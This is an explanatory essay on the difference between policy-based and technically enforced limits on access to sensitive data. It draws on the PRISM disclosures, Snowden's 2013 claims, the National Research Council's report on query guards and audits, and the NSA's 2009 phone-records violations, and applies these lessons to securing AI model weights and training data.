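# Policy-based and technically enforced limits on access to sensitive data: from the PRISM disclosures to AI model weights and training data

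## The 2013 claim and what AI companies have to protect

An organisation that holds sensitive data can restrict its own staff in two ways. A policy-based limit is a rule against an action that the computer system would still carry out. With a technically enforced limit, the system itself blocks the action or cannot perform it. For example, a hospital relies on policy if it tells nurses to open only their own patients' records, and on technical enforcement if its software prevents them from opening any others.

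The difference between policy-based and technically enforced limits became a public issue in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked classified files and then said that only policy restrained searches of the agency's databases. Companies that build advanced AI now have a similar problem, because some of their staff need to work with files that would be very damaging to lose, and governments may want those files too.

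### PRISM and Section 702

The NSA intercepts foreign communications for the US government. PRISM is the code name for its collection of emails, chats, files and other internet communications from American companies. The programme began in 2007 and has run under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) since 2008. The most detailed official account is a 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent US agency. The report describes the programme as it stood that year.

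In ordinary FISA surveillance, the government generally has to show a judge probable cause to believe that the target is an agent of a foreign power. Section 702 removes that requirement for foreigners abroad. According to PCLOB, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify each year the categories of intelligence they want, such as international terrorism. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certifications and the agencies' written procedures for choosing targets and handling the information they collect. It does not see or approve the individual targets, which the government estimated at 89,138 in 2013.

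PCLOB illustrates the next step with an invented example. The NSA learns that "John Target", a foreigner outside the United States, uses an email address at an American provider to discuss terrorism with associates. The NSA marks the address for collection, and the FBI passes it to the provider, which has already received a written directive compelling its help. The provider must then hand over all messages to or from that address until the government withdraws the address. A provider can challenge a directive in the surveillance court, and the government can ask the same court to force a provider that refuses to comply. At this stage, the government can use only a specific identifier, such as an email address or phone number, and not a person's name or a word such as "bomb".

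As of mid-2011, PRISM supplied 91 percent of the internet communications that the NSA acquired this way each year. The rest came from "upstream" collection, in which the companies that run the internet's main cables help the NSA pick out traffic as it passes.

The government stores the collected messages in databases. It could usually keep unreviewed material for up to five years after the certification expired (two for upstream internet traffic), though a senior official could extend that limit. The NSA received everything from PRISM, and the CIA and FBI could receive copies of part of it. Trained and authorised staff at all three agencies could run a query, meaning a search of the stored messages by email address, phone number, keyword or other term. A query collects nothing new, but it lets an analyst look for people who were never targets, because an American's messages to a target are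 stored too.

According to PCLOB, the CIA ran about 1,900 queries of message content in 2013 using Americans' identifiers. The FBI, which could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes, did not count its queries, but PCLOB judged the number "substantial". The agencies had rules for these queries, and the government had to report the agencies' compliance to the court.

### The dispute over "direct access"

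In one of the first reports, a Washington Post story based on a top-secret document, Gellman and Poitras (2013) wrote that the NSA and FBI were "tapping directly into the central servers" of nine internet companies (*Google, Facebook, Apple, Yahoo deny giving NSA direct access to servers*). All nine denied it. Google's chief executive, Larry Page, and chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote that the government had neither direct access nor a "back door" to the company's data centres, according to KUNC's *Tech Giants Deny Granting NSA 'Direct Access' To Servers* (2013).

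The government supported the companies' account. In a fact sheet of 8 June, the Director of National Intelligence called PRISM an internal government computer system and said that the government "does not unilaterally obtain information" from company servers. Lawfare's *DNI Statement on "Facts on the Collection of Intelligence"* (2013) reproduces the fact sheet.

The dispute was partly about the word "direct". It could mean that NSA analysts had free access to Google's machines, or only that the data came from Google rather than from a cable. The New York Times reported an arrangement closer to the second meaning. People briefed on the discussions told the paper that one plan at Google and Facebook was to build secure portals, in some instances on company servers. The government would post a request, the company would deposit the data, and the government would collect it. The Times compared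 this to a locked mailbox to which the government had the key. Company lawyers reviewed the requests first, and the companies sent nothing automatically or in bulk. The Post had found a second classified document, which described NSA managers sending instructions to "equipment installed at company-controlled locations". Kevin Drum quoted both papers in Mother Jones and found the Times's version more plausible, but noted that nobody had explained how automated the system was.

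Drum also assumed that the companies were answering individual FISA warrants, but the Board's later account contradicts this. A directive under Section 702 required a company to hand over the communications of any accounts the government later named, and no judge reviewed the names. On the evidence that has since come out, the companies were right that the NSA could not take data on its own, as were the early reports that collection was large and that no court approved it person by person.

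The company could examine a demand before delivering the data, but its control ended at delivery. After that, only the agencies themselves could limit who read the messages. Snowden went on to talk about this later stage.

### What Snowden said on 17 June 2013

Ten days after the Post's story, the Guardian put questions from readers and journalists to Snowden in a live online session. Snowden was 29 and had left the United States for Hong Kong. He had been able to copy the files he leaked because of his earlier work as a contract systems administrator. According to Digital Trends' *What we learned from NSA leaker Edward Snowden's live Q&A*, he gave 18 answers in about 90 minutes.

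One questioner, Anthony De Rosa, asked Snowden to define "direct access" in as much detail as possible. According to the transcript that Common Dreams published, Snowden replied that more detail was coming. He said that, in general, an analyst at the NSA, FBI, CIA or another agency with access to query "raw SIGINT databases" could "get results for anything they want". SIGINT is signals intelligence, and "raw" means that nobody has yet removed the private information about Americans that the rules protect. Snowden added that the restrictions "are policy based, not technically based, and can change at any time".

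This is Snowden's own description, typed in a live chat. It is not the text of a leaked document, and the answer cited none. It deserves some weight as testimony from a person who had worked inside the system, but it bundles together several claims, and they could turn out differently:

1. An analyst with access could search for anything. The claim covers only people who already had permission to query raw data. Snowden did not say how many people that was.
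2. Only policy forbade improper searches. If so, the software would have run a search for an ex-girlfriend's emails as readily as one for a terrorist's. Any system that refused such a search would be an exception.
3. The policy could change at any time. Snowden did not say who could change it, which makes a large difference. A rule that a manager can rewrite alone is weaker than one that needs a court's approval.
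4. Audits were weak. An audit is a later check of recorded actions, so it can catch or deter misuse but does not block it. Snowden called the audits "cursory, incomplete, and easily fooled by fake justifications". The one figure in the answer, that auditors checked 5 percent of queries, was for GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart.

Half an hour later, another reader asked whether Snowden stood by his earlier claim that he could have wiretapped anyone, even the president, from his desk at work. Snowden said he did and added two remarks about the protections for Americans. The first was that policy is "a one-way ratchet that only loosens". This is a much stronger claim than that policy can change, and it is easier to refute, because one clear case of a rule that became stricter and stayed that way would disprove it.

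Snowden also said that a technical protection did exist, but a "very weak" one. It was a filter near the point where data entered the NSA's systems, meant to screen out Americans' communications. He said that it was always out of date, that the NSA set it as permissively as the rules allowed, and that it "can be stripped out at any time".

PCLOB describes filters of roughly this kind on upstream collection, which use internet addresses to discard messages with both ends inside the United States. They sometimes failed, for example when a message between two Americans travelled through a foreign server. The government conceded an error rate of up to 0.197 percent for single messages, and the surveillance court estimated in 2011 that this could let in tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. Snowden's more serious complaint was that someone could remove the filter "at any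 time". That is hard to reconcile with the rest of what he said, because he had used the same words about policy. If the people under a technical limit can remove it whenever they like, it may not protect much more than a written rule does.

Commentators disagreed about whether any of this was news. Talking Points Memo's *Snowden Promises 'More Detail' Is Coming On NSA's Direct Access* reported it more mildly, as an acknowledgement that policy restricted the NSA more than technology did. Drum, again in Mother Jones, called the reply "weirdly nonresponsive" because De Rosa had asked about company servers and Snowden had answered about NSA databases. That criticism seems fair. Drum also thought Snowden was probably talking about metadata (who contacted whom, and when), not what people wrote. This fits less well with the rest of the session, where Snowden told the journalist Glenn Greenwald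 that an analyst who targeted an email address also got the content and attachments.

Drum made a broader objection in Mother Jones' *When You Get Right Down To It, Everything is Policy* (2013). Once a capability exists, he argued, "policy is always the only restriction", whether that policy is a law, a court order or an internal rule. Social Security is also only a policy, and people do not usually call it insecure for that reason. Drum did think people could legitimately complain that so many of the NSA's policies were secret. If his broader objection holds, Snowden's contrast between policy and technology was never meaningful, for the NSA or for anyone else who holds sensitive data.

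### What AI companies hold, and who can reach it

A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a fairly short program and an enormous list of numbers, called the model weights. The weights start out random. During training, the model processes a vast amount of text in batches, and the weights are adjusted after each batch to improve its predictions slightly. By the end, the weights encode nearly everything the model can do, and the company has spent a great deal of money on computing to find them.

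The result is still an ordinary set of files. A model with 65 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. The largest models are many times bigger but can still be copied.

Customers normally have no access to these files. They send a question to the company's servers and get an answer back, so the company can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other hardware, where none of those controls apply, and can train it further to make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

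The company also cannot take the copy back. It can replace a stolen password, but stolen weights keep working, and the thief can pass them on. Something similar happened in 2023, when somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA models on a public forum about a week after Meta had offered them to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. The loss is close to permanent, although a stolen model becomes less valuable as better ones appear.

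Training data is the material a model learns from: web pages, books, computer code, examples written by paid workers and, at some companies, users' conversations. It can include personal details, licensed works and trade secrets. Stored conversations are the nearest thing an AI company has to the NSA's databases, because an employee with the right access could look up a particular person's account and read what they wrote. The weights can't be searched this way, but models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a thief who takes only the weights may also get some of the data.

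An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, such as an employee or contractor. Snowden was an insider at the NSA. At an AI company, insiders include researchers who load the weights to run experiments, and administrators, who configure the systems and can therefore often bypass limits set for everyone else. An outside hacker who steals an insider's login can do whatever that insider could, so limits on insiders matter even if a company trusts all its staff.

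Here, an agency is a government body that seeks or holds access to data or models. The NSA sought data from Google and also had to restrain thousands of its own insiders. An agency with legal powers may not need to defeat a company's technical protections. Under Section 702, the NSA sent a directive and the company's own staff retrieved the data.

Audits are less useful for protecting model weights than for policing database searches. If an auditor finds that an analyst looked up a former partner, the agency can dismiss the analyst and delete the results. If an auditor finds that someone copied the weights last month, the company may learn who did it, but by then the copy could be anywhere.

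## What makes a limit policy-based or technically enforced

On the day of the live session, Micah Lee, a technologist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, said he was not certain what Snowden's remark meant. But he thought that an analyst with permission to search the database could search all of it, because there were no technical "'permission denied'-type barriers", as Resnikoff (2013) reported in *Snowden speaks*. That phrase comes close to a definition of technically enforced limits.

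### The two definitions

To find out whether a limit is policy-based or technically enforced, someone with a valid login has to try the forbidden action, such as running a search. The limit is technically enforced if the system refuses the search or cannot perform it, and policy-based if the search runs, even if the person is later fired for it.

The same limit can be technically enforced for one person and policy-based for another. Hospital software might block a nurse from opening records on another ward, while only a policy stops the database administrator, who is able to open any of them. Calling the records "technically protected" therefore means little without saying against whom.

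There is also a difference between a system that refuses and one that cannot comply. A database that refuses a search still holds the data, and somebody can change its settings so that the search runs. No setting will bring back a message that the operator never stored, or unlock one if only the sender and the recipient have the key. (The operator could still start storing new messages tomorrow.)

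Audits are policy-based limits, even though software usually keeps the records. The search still runs, and somebody may or may not look at the record afterwards.

Deterrence uses the prospect of punishment to discourage people from breaking a rule. It relies on audits, and it works only on people who expect to be caught and care about the consequences. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute told Resnikoff that Snowden seemed to be saying analysts didn't need to worry much about being caught. The consequences did not deter Snowden himself, who leaked the files and then gave his own name.

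A law can be either a policy-based or a technically enforced limit, because whether a rule is a law depends on who made it, not on how it is enforced. A statute can forbid a search that the software still allows, or it can order an agency to build software that blocks the search. An office manager can also order such software. A law counts as a technically enforced limit only if something in the system enforces it.

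### Isolation, a guard and an audit

The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) is the best public guide to the parts of a technical limit on intelligence data. After the Snowden leaks, President Obama asked whether new software could let the agencies collect less in bulk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence funded the study, and a committee of nine, including the computer scientists Butler Lampson and Susan Landau, had five months to complete it.

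Under its instructions, the committee could not make recommendations. It learned about the NSA's practices largely from official briefings. It asked three civil liberties groups for comments but received none, and it wrote that it would be "naive" to claim to know what happened inside the agency. The report is therefore better evidence of how such controls work than of which ones the NSA had.

The committee concluded that no software could fully replace bulk collection, because an agency that identifies a new suspect can look up that person's past calls only if somebody stored them. The alternative was to control what analysts do with the stored data, either manually, through training, approval and review by people, or automatically, with software.

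An automatic control has three parts: isolation, query checking, and auditing. A boundary surrounds the data, and analysts can cross it only by sending a query to a component called the guard. The guard checks each query against the rules and allows or refuses it. It also records every query and result in a log for auditing. A separate boundary around the log prevents the people whose queries it records from editing it.

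Suppose an analyst asks for every phone number that has been in contact with a known target's phones in the past month. The committee thought software could evaluate a request like this by comparing the target's numbers with an approved list and checking the dates. The NSA already had some pre-approved queries.

Other rules are harder to automate. The usual method is to tag each record with the people who may see it, as in Accumulo, a database the NSA developed. But tags cannot express a rule such as "trace contacts for at most two hops", which lets an analyst look at a target's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, but no further. Tags fail here because the rule restricts the path of the search, even if an analyst might be allowed to see any one of the records on its own.

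Rules that call for judgement are even harder to enforce technically. At the time, analysts could search the NSA's bulk records of domestic phone calls only if they had "reasonable and articulable suspicion" that the target belonged to a foreign terrorist organisation. Software can confirm that an authorised person approved the number, but not that the suspicion was reasonable, so part of the limit remains policy even when the software works perfectly.

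A side benefit of turning rules into software is that somebody has to decide exactly what the rules mean. The National Research Council found that the existing rules contained conflicting definitions and inconsistencies. Human reviewers can overlook such problems for years.

### The parts that have to work

The protections fail if the guard makes a mistake. Even if the guard works perfectly, they fail if an attacker takes over the host, the committee's term for the machine or software that maintains the boundary. The program that runs the queries must also return exactly what the analyst asked for. The guard, the host and this program make up the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its protections to hold.

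Engineers try to keep the trusted computing base small, because they can check a short program much more thoroughly than a long one. This is difficult with large collections of data, since a general-purpose database usually has tens of millions of lines of code. The National Research Council describes ways to move much of that code outside the trusted part.

One way to limit a storage system's access to data is to encrypt each block before storing it and attach a code that reveals any later change. The storage system then never has the data in readable form, and it cannot alter a block without the trusted part of the system detecting the change. It still has to keep the blocks safe, but nobody has to trust it with their contents.

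A second method lets an untrusted database run the search but requires proof that it returned nothing extra. Each phone record has the form (from, to, time). If the analyst asks who was in contact with number X, the database must give a small trusted program the encrypted records behind its answer. The program decrypts them and checks that every number Y in the answer appears in a record (X, Y, time) or (Y, X, time). The check shows that the analyst has learned nothing beyond X's contacts, as the privacy rule requires, though the answer may omit some of them.

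The guard closely resembles the reference monitor, a much older idea that Anderson (1972) described in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders away, so Anderson's panel considered a malicious insider, meaning a user who already had legitimate access.

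A reference monitor checks every attempt to use a file, program or device against a table of permissions. Each row of the table is a user or program, each column is something it might want to use, and the cells list what it may do, such as read or write. The panel set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every request goes through it, without exception.
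- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's panel applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the operating system performed some tasks for the program, such as reading and writing data, and the hardware suspended the check while most of the operating system was running, which broke the second requirement. The operating system could not serve as the reference monitor itself, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Teams that tried to break in had succeeded several times.

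Many weak designs still fail the second requirement. If a search page blocks searches for certain names but staff can also send commands directly to the database, the page protects the data only from people who don't know about the direct route or can't use it.

### Where software needs people

The National Research Council admits that, even with automatic controls, people with proper access can always misuse what they see, which matters for judging Snowden's claim. The committee compares such misuse to copying a film by pointing a camera at the screen. An analyst who has read a message can repeat it to a friend, and only the threat of punishment discourages that.

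The problem grows as analysts put results into spreadsheets, combine them with other data and share them with colleagues. If 200 analysts each retrieve 50 records, 10,000 records may be outside the guard's control, and a single analyst or administrator could end up with all of them. Engineers have built systems that track classified data through later processing, but attempts to use them in practice have failed. These systems tend to give all their output the highest classification, which makes it hard to use.

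The guard is still useful, because an analyst who can search only approved numbers might leak those results but cannot browse through everyone else's calls. The gap is also much narrower for AI model weights than for messages, because nobody can memorise 130 gigabytes of numbers the way they can remember a phone number seen on a screen. A limit on copying the files therefore covers most of the danger.

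The committee also admitted that automatic controls need human checks. People have to make sure that the controls are switched on and that the settings match the rules, and they have to decide cases too complicated for software. The alternative would be to secure every step from raw data to search result against any tampering, which the committee called "rigid and unworkable".

It also noted that most controls, manual or automatic, are aimed at analysts and others with little authority. Catching misconduct by senior people requires several independent audits. Those who distrust the government will say that its experts could override any automatic control, and the committee did not claim to have an answer. It accepted that some risk would remain, "tempered by trust in those who manage the system".

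### Privacy by policy and privacy by architecture

*Engineering Privacy* (Spiekermann and Cranor, 2009) makes a similar but not identical distinction between "privacy-by-policy" and "privacy-by-architecture". Under privacy-by-policy, a company tells people what it collects and offers them choices about it. Under privacy-by-architecture, it designs its systems to collect as little identifiable data as possible, for example by leaving the data and the processing on the user's own device.

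Lecture slides by Kafura (2009), in *Designing for Privacy*, give the example of a service that depends on the user's location. The service can send the location to a central server, which could then pass it on to others, or it can work without sending the location to the server.

The same slides place "compliance engines", programs that check each access to personal data against the company's rules, under privacy by policy. But a compliance engine that refuses forbidden accesses is a guard, which makes the limit technically enforced. The two classifications differ because privacy researchers were asking whether users have to trust the company, and users do have to trust a company that both holds the data and runs the guard.

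Privacy law often assumes that whoever holds the data deserves trust. Diaz, Tene and Gürses (2013) point out in *Hero or Villain* that constitutional privacy rights are based on distrust of the state, whereas the newer laws on personal information do little to protect people from surveillance. Privacy by architecture applies the same distrust to whoever holds the data.

Not holding the data is the strongest protection available, because a company cannot misuse or hand over what it doesn't have, but it is uncommon. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that privacy technologies had not become standard, with a few exceptions such as encryption. Often the holder needs the data. An intelligence agency cannot search messages it never collected, and an AI company cannot run a model without the weights. Both have to rely mostly on rules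 and on safeguards they control themselves, so Kevin Drum's objection applies most strongly to them.

### Is policy always the only restriction?

Josh Marshall wrote at Talking Points Memo that the one significant thing in the live session was Snowden's focus on what was technically possible at the NSA rather than what policy allowed. Drum replied in Mother Jones that policy is "always the only restriction" once a capability exists.

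The argument can be extended to technical limits, since a guard that someone decided to install can also be removed. Someone ultimately has the authority to change any limit that an organisation places on itself. The National Research Council's second admission supports this, since people have to keep the automatic controls switched on.

But Drum doesn't specify who has the capability. The NSA as a whole may be able to run any search it likes while a particular analyst cannot, because a guard refuses and the analyst has no power over the guard. Snowden was talking about analysts, so if the NSA had guards that worked, his claim was false for those analysts, whatever the agency's director could have ordered. Drum's objection holds for the people at the top of an organisation, but not for most of the people below them.

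Limits also differ in who can change them, how many people that takes, how long it takes and who would notice. Drum partly accepts this, since he says that some kinds of policy are better than others. These differences do not support Snowden's contrast between policy and technical limits, because a policy can be the stronger limit on all four counts. To repeal a surveillance statute, Congress has to pass a bill, usually over months and in public, while an administrator may be able to delete a line from a filter in a minute without anyone noticing. The National Research Council says only that manual controls may be easier to override, because technical changes are usually harder to make than procedural ones.

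Changing a limit is different from breaking it. A statute is hard to change, but an analyst may be able to break it just by typing an illegal search and pressing Enter. A software filter that blocks the search is hard for the analyst to get around, but an administrator can easily change it. A strong limit has to resist both change and violation, which usually takes a technical barrier and a policy that makes the barrier difficult to remove.

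An organisation can also give up some of its power to change the limit. The National Research Council discusses leaving phone records with the phone companies, so that an agency would have to send each company a query. The agency could not remove that limit by changing its own settings. However, searches would be slower, and the companies might have little reason to cooperate. A new law could also compel them to hand over all the records, so Drum's point still applies, though less strongly.

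Making a limit harder to change does not always make it better, because rules contain mistakes and emergencies happen. For example, a hospital that made its limits on access to records impossible to override could harm a patient who arrives unconscious. The committee treats how hard a limit should be to change as a policy judgement.

### Four questions to ask of any limit

The difference between breaking and changing a limit leads to four questions.

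1. **Does the forbidden action fail?** This alone decides whether a limit is policy-based or technically enforced. The organisation should test it on the real system, because a guard can look sound on paper and still let things through. According to the National Research Council, the only practical test is to send forbidden queries into the running system on purpose and see whether the controls catch them.

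2. **Who can switch the limit off?** The answer should include administrators, the managers who can give them orders, and the people who write the software. Anderson's panel worried that a programmer could leave a hidden "trap door" that suspended the controls, and wanted only people with full security clearance to write the security code. It also matters how many people have to agree. *Protection of Information*, a summary of well-known design principles for secure systems, includes "separation of privilege", the idea behind requiring two people to approve an action. Under such dual authorisation, one dishonest administrator is not enough.

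3. **Does switching it off leave a trace?** A trace is useful only if the person who changed the limit cannot erase it and somebody else reads it. The National Research Council observed that operating systems write enormous logs of security events and that people seldom look at them.

4. **Can an outsider check it?** Cavoukian and Jutla, in *Privacy policies are not enough we need software transparency*, note that it is difficult for anyone to verify what companies say about privacy. An outsider who cannot check has to take the organisation's word for the other three answers.

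Secrecy makes the fourth question hard for an intelligence agency, but the National Research Council suggests a partial way around it. Cryptographers publish their methods and keep only the keys secret, which lets many people look for flaws. An agency could likewise publish its rules and the software that enforces them, and keep the actual queries classified. Outsiders would then know what the software is supposed to do, but not whether the agency was running the published version. Attestation, a signed hardware report of the code on a machine, is meant to address that problem.

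*Privacy and Data Protection by Design* distinguishes blind trust from trust that outsiders can verify. Most organisations that hold sensitive data still ask for something close to blind trust.

The last three questions also apply to written rules. They measure how much a limit is worth, and a technically enforced limit that does poorly on them may be worth less than a well-supervised rule.

### Hard cases

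A warning box tells the analyst that a search may be illegal and offers a button to continue. This limit is policy-based because the search runs if the analyst clicks the button. The box can still remind careless analysts of the rule, and if the system records the click, nobody who clicked can later claim not to have known.

If a search will not run until the user types a justification, the system technically enforces the requirement to type something. Having a good reason is still a matter of policy, because the software accepts false reasons as well as true ones. Snowden's complaint that "fake justifications" easily fooled the auditors was about this gap. If a second person must read the reason and approve the search before it runs, the system also blocks unapproved searches, although the protection depends on how carefully that person reviews them.

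A search tool might leave out a sensitive collection unless the user ticks a box to include it. This limit is also policy-based, because anyone can tick the box. It is still useful because many violations are accidents, and a good default prevents accidental searches, though it does almost nothing to stop deliberate ones. The official bodies that had examined the NSA by 2015 reported documented errors but no deliberate attempts to get around the procedures, according to the National Research Council. They could have missed some. *Bridging the Gap Between Privacy and Design* notes that policymakers increasingly recognize that technology can "settle policy" through configuration and interfaces. The FBI later changed a default of this kind to reduce improper searches.

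A filter set in one configuration file blocks an analyst's forbidden searches, so the limit is technically enforced for analysts. But anyone who can edit the file can change the filter, so for them the limit is close to a written rule. The NSA's filter for Americans' communications worked this way, if Snowden described it correctly.

The organisation can make the filter much stronger without changing how it works, by requiring two people to approve any edit, recording each edit in a log that the administrators do not control, and running daily test searches that the filter should block. The analyst would see no difference, and an outsider who knew only that "the system has a filter" could not tell whether these safeguards were in place.

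When a data holder encrypts its data and keeps the key, the encryption is a technically enforced limit against a thief who steals the disks, because the thief can't read what is on them. It does little against the holder's own staff if the software decrypts the data for anyone with a login. It also does not stop a government from ordering the holder to decrypt the data and hand it over. Judging a company's claim that its data is encrypted therefore requires knowing who can use the key.

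Snowden said in the live session that "encryption works" if people implement it properly, but that the NSA could often get around it because the devices at either end were so poorly protected, according to the transcript from Common Dreams. Whoever controls a machine that decrypts data may not need to break the encryption.

If only the customer has the encryption key, whoever holds the data cannot read it or hand over a readable copy. This works well for storage but is much harder when the holder has to use the data. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but in 2015 the National Research Council estimated that the best general methods were at least a million times too slow. In practice, most organisations decrypt data to use it. An AI company can encrypt its model weights on disk, but it normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and the protection then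 depends on who controls the machine.

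## How US agencies replaced written rules with software limits

Two cases are a good test of what Snowden said about searches, because in both a court made the government explain what had gone wrong, and much of the paperwork later became public. The first is the NSA's collection of phone records, which got the agency into trouble in 2009, four years before Snowden spoke. The second is the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data, where most of the trouble came after 2013. Each agency started with a written rule, broke it thousands of times and then changed its software.

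### The phone records and the alert list

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began letting the NSA collect phone records in bulk. The records showed which number had called which, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. Nearly all of them belonged to people under no suspicion, so the court let the NSA search only on numbers that met the standard of reasonable, articulable suspicion. A search could trace contacts up to three hops from an approved number.

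The NSA already kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared incoming records with the list and alerted staff to matches. According to an order by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009), only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009 had met the suspicion standard. The NSA had therefore been running thousands of forbidden comparisons a day for more than two and a half years.

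The Department of Justice set out the government's defence in its *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009). The NSA had split the alert list into approved and unapproved numbers. If an approved number matched, the software could automatically trace its contacts. A match on an unapproved number only triggered an alert, and staff could then decide whether to seek approval. The NSA's lawyers had accepted this because they read the court's rule as covering only "archived" data, the agency's term for records already in the databases that analysts use.

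The court replied that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA decided when to archive a record, so the rule would have applied only when the NSA chose. The software enforced the rule as its designers understood it, which was not the limit the court had set.

The NSA had also wrongly reported to the court in August 2006 that every foreign number on the list had met the standard, and it repeated this in later reports. The lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was true, but nobody corrected the false claim. The mistake was discovered on 9 January 2009, when Justice Department lawyers discussed how the list worked during a briefing at the NSA.

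### Analysts who did not know what they were searching

Manual searches by analysts caused a separate problem. Until February 2009, the NSA relied on analysts to enter only approved numbers, a simple policy-based limit. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers that no one had first checked against the suspicion standard. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the analysts did not realise they were searching the restricted records. These were easy to confuse with other phone records that the NSA had collected under presidential authority, which the court's rule did not cover.

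The NSA retrained its staff and changed the search tool so that analysts had to switch on access to the restricted records and acknowledge that they were using them. The new version warned analysts but did not block unapproved searches, and it didn't work very well. One analyst failed to install it and searched on five unapproved numbers. Others made similar mistakes after the NSA had fully introduced it.

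The two official accounts of those later mistakes conflict. The court's order refers to two analysts and 280 numbers between about 10 December 2008 and 23 January 2009. In an internal review finished in June, the NSA (2009) reported three analysts and 14 numbers between 1 November and 23 January. The figure of 14 is therefore not a reliable count of improper searches even for that winter, and it excludes the much larger episode of April 2008. The NSA added that none of the 14 numbers belonged to an American, and that each analyst seemed to think he or she was searching a different collection.

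Another tool showed analysts whether a phone number appeared anywhere in the NSA's collections and how active it was. From May 2006 until February 2009, it also searched the restricted records, even when the number was unapproved or the analyst had no permission to use those records. It returned only totals and dates, not the numbers at the other end of the calls. But it merged the results from all the collections, so users could not tell which collection a result came from.

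### The revoked certificate and the Emphatic Access Restriction

On 20 February 2009 the NSA made two changes to the main phone-records database. The first was to revoke a system-level certificate, a digital credential that programs had been using to search the database automatically. This shut out every automated tool at once, including any that the agency had not yet noticed.

The second change, which the NSA called the Emphatic Access Restriction, turned the limit on analysts' searches of this database from a policy-based one into a technically enforced one. When an analyst entered a number as the starting point for tracing contacts, the software checked whether the number was approved and refused the search if it was not. NSA staff tested the restriction by entering searches and examining the results and the logs.

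The new restriction had gaps, which the NSA described in its own review:

- It did not cover a second database, which held the details of individual calls, whereas the main one held summaries of who had been in contact with whom. The second database sat outside the NSA's standard systems. A pop-up window reminded analysts to use only approved numbers, but nothing stopped them from using others.
- It checked the number at the start of a search but not how far the search went. In June 2009 the NSA was still testing software to enforce the three-hop limit.
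- It also blocked the technicians who check that records are in the right format, and who had permission to search on unapproved numbers. The NSA was building a bypass for them. This seems reasonable, but a bypass is one more thing that the agency has to protect.

The NSA's oversight office had not audited the second database before January 2009, because it didn't know the database existed. For almost three years, authorised analysts could access its records with no technical barrier and no audits. The system logged searches throughout, and later checks of samples from those logs found nothing improper, so the gap may have done little harm.

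Analysts could also view search results without the restriction once the results had left the main database. Over the years, about 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had received access to an NSA database that contained some of these results, with Americans' details still included. In the summer of 2008 the NSA disabled the button that linked to this database, but its address still worked for anyone who had kept it. The NSA did not close the outside accounts until June 2009. Anderson's 1972 rule that every request must go through the guard would have prohibited this access.

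### Why the court did not trust the software

The government told the court that the February changes made further action unnecessary. The court disagreed, writing in its order of 2 March 2009 that the NSA had broken the rules on searches so often that those rules had "never functioned effectively".

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had good reasons to doubt a software fix. The previous one had failed to prevent hundreds of further violations, and the NSA was still finding new problems, the latest only two weeks earlier. In a separate case, the agency had admitted that a filter meant to stop it from collecting too much had not worked at one site since the site opened in July 2008, and nobody had noticed until January. This gives some support to Snowden's low opinion of the NSA's filters, although he was talking about a different kind of failure.

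The court let the NSA keep collecting phone records but took away its power to decide which numbers it could search. The government had to ask the court's permission case by case. If there was an imminent threat to someone's life, it could search without permission but had to report the search by the end of the next business day. Before it would consider restoring normal access, the court also required a sworn statement that the technical fixes had passed tests.

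The NSA's review then compared 248 parts of the system with 93 requirements and found nine new areas of concern. The agency concluded that there was no single cause. The people who ran the programme, built the technology, gave legal advice and handled oversight had "a basic lack of shared understanding" of how the whole system worked. The NSA had already admitted to the court that no one person fully understood the system's technical design.

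Not knowing every route to the data was a more serious problem than a missing barrier, because the NSA could not restrict routes it had not identified. It had to inspect the entire system to find them. Internal audits found no further violations between 17 March, when the court approved the first batch of numbers, and the end of the review in June.

### The NSA's defence and the analysts who spied on partners

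On 12 June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told a Senate committee that Snowden's claim that he could have tapped almost anyone's calls or emails was false. Alexander said he knew of no way to do it. In July the agency told the Guardian that only staff who needed its search tools could use them, that technical, manual and supervisory checks prevented deliberate misuse, and that it could audit every search.

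The events of 2009 partly support this defence. The NSA had at least one real technical check, and the violations it reported that year seem to have resulted from confusion rather than spying for private reasons.

Deliberate misuse also happened. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, sent Senator Charles Grassley a list of twelve confirmed cases since 2003 of people intentionally misusing the agency's surveillance systems. Most had looked into partners, former partners or other people they were romantically interested in. In 2005, someone searched for six email addresses belonging to an American former girlfriend on their first day with access, and an audit caught this four days later. In another case, an employee listened to the calls of several foreign women over about five years, and the NSA found out only because one of the women became suspicious.

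In both cases the system carried out the request, so the limit was policy-based, as Snowden said. An audit worked well in the first case and failed in the second. Twelve cases in a decade is few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff, but the count includes only people the NSA caught or who confessed. The cases are also hard to reconcile with the National Research Council's statement, two years later, that official bodies had found errors but no deliberate attempts to get around the procedures.

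### How the FBI searched for Americans

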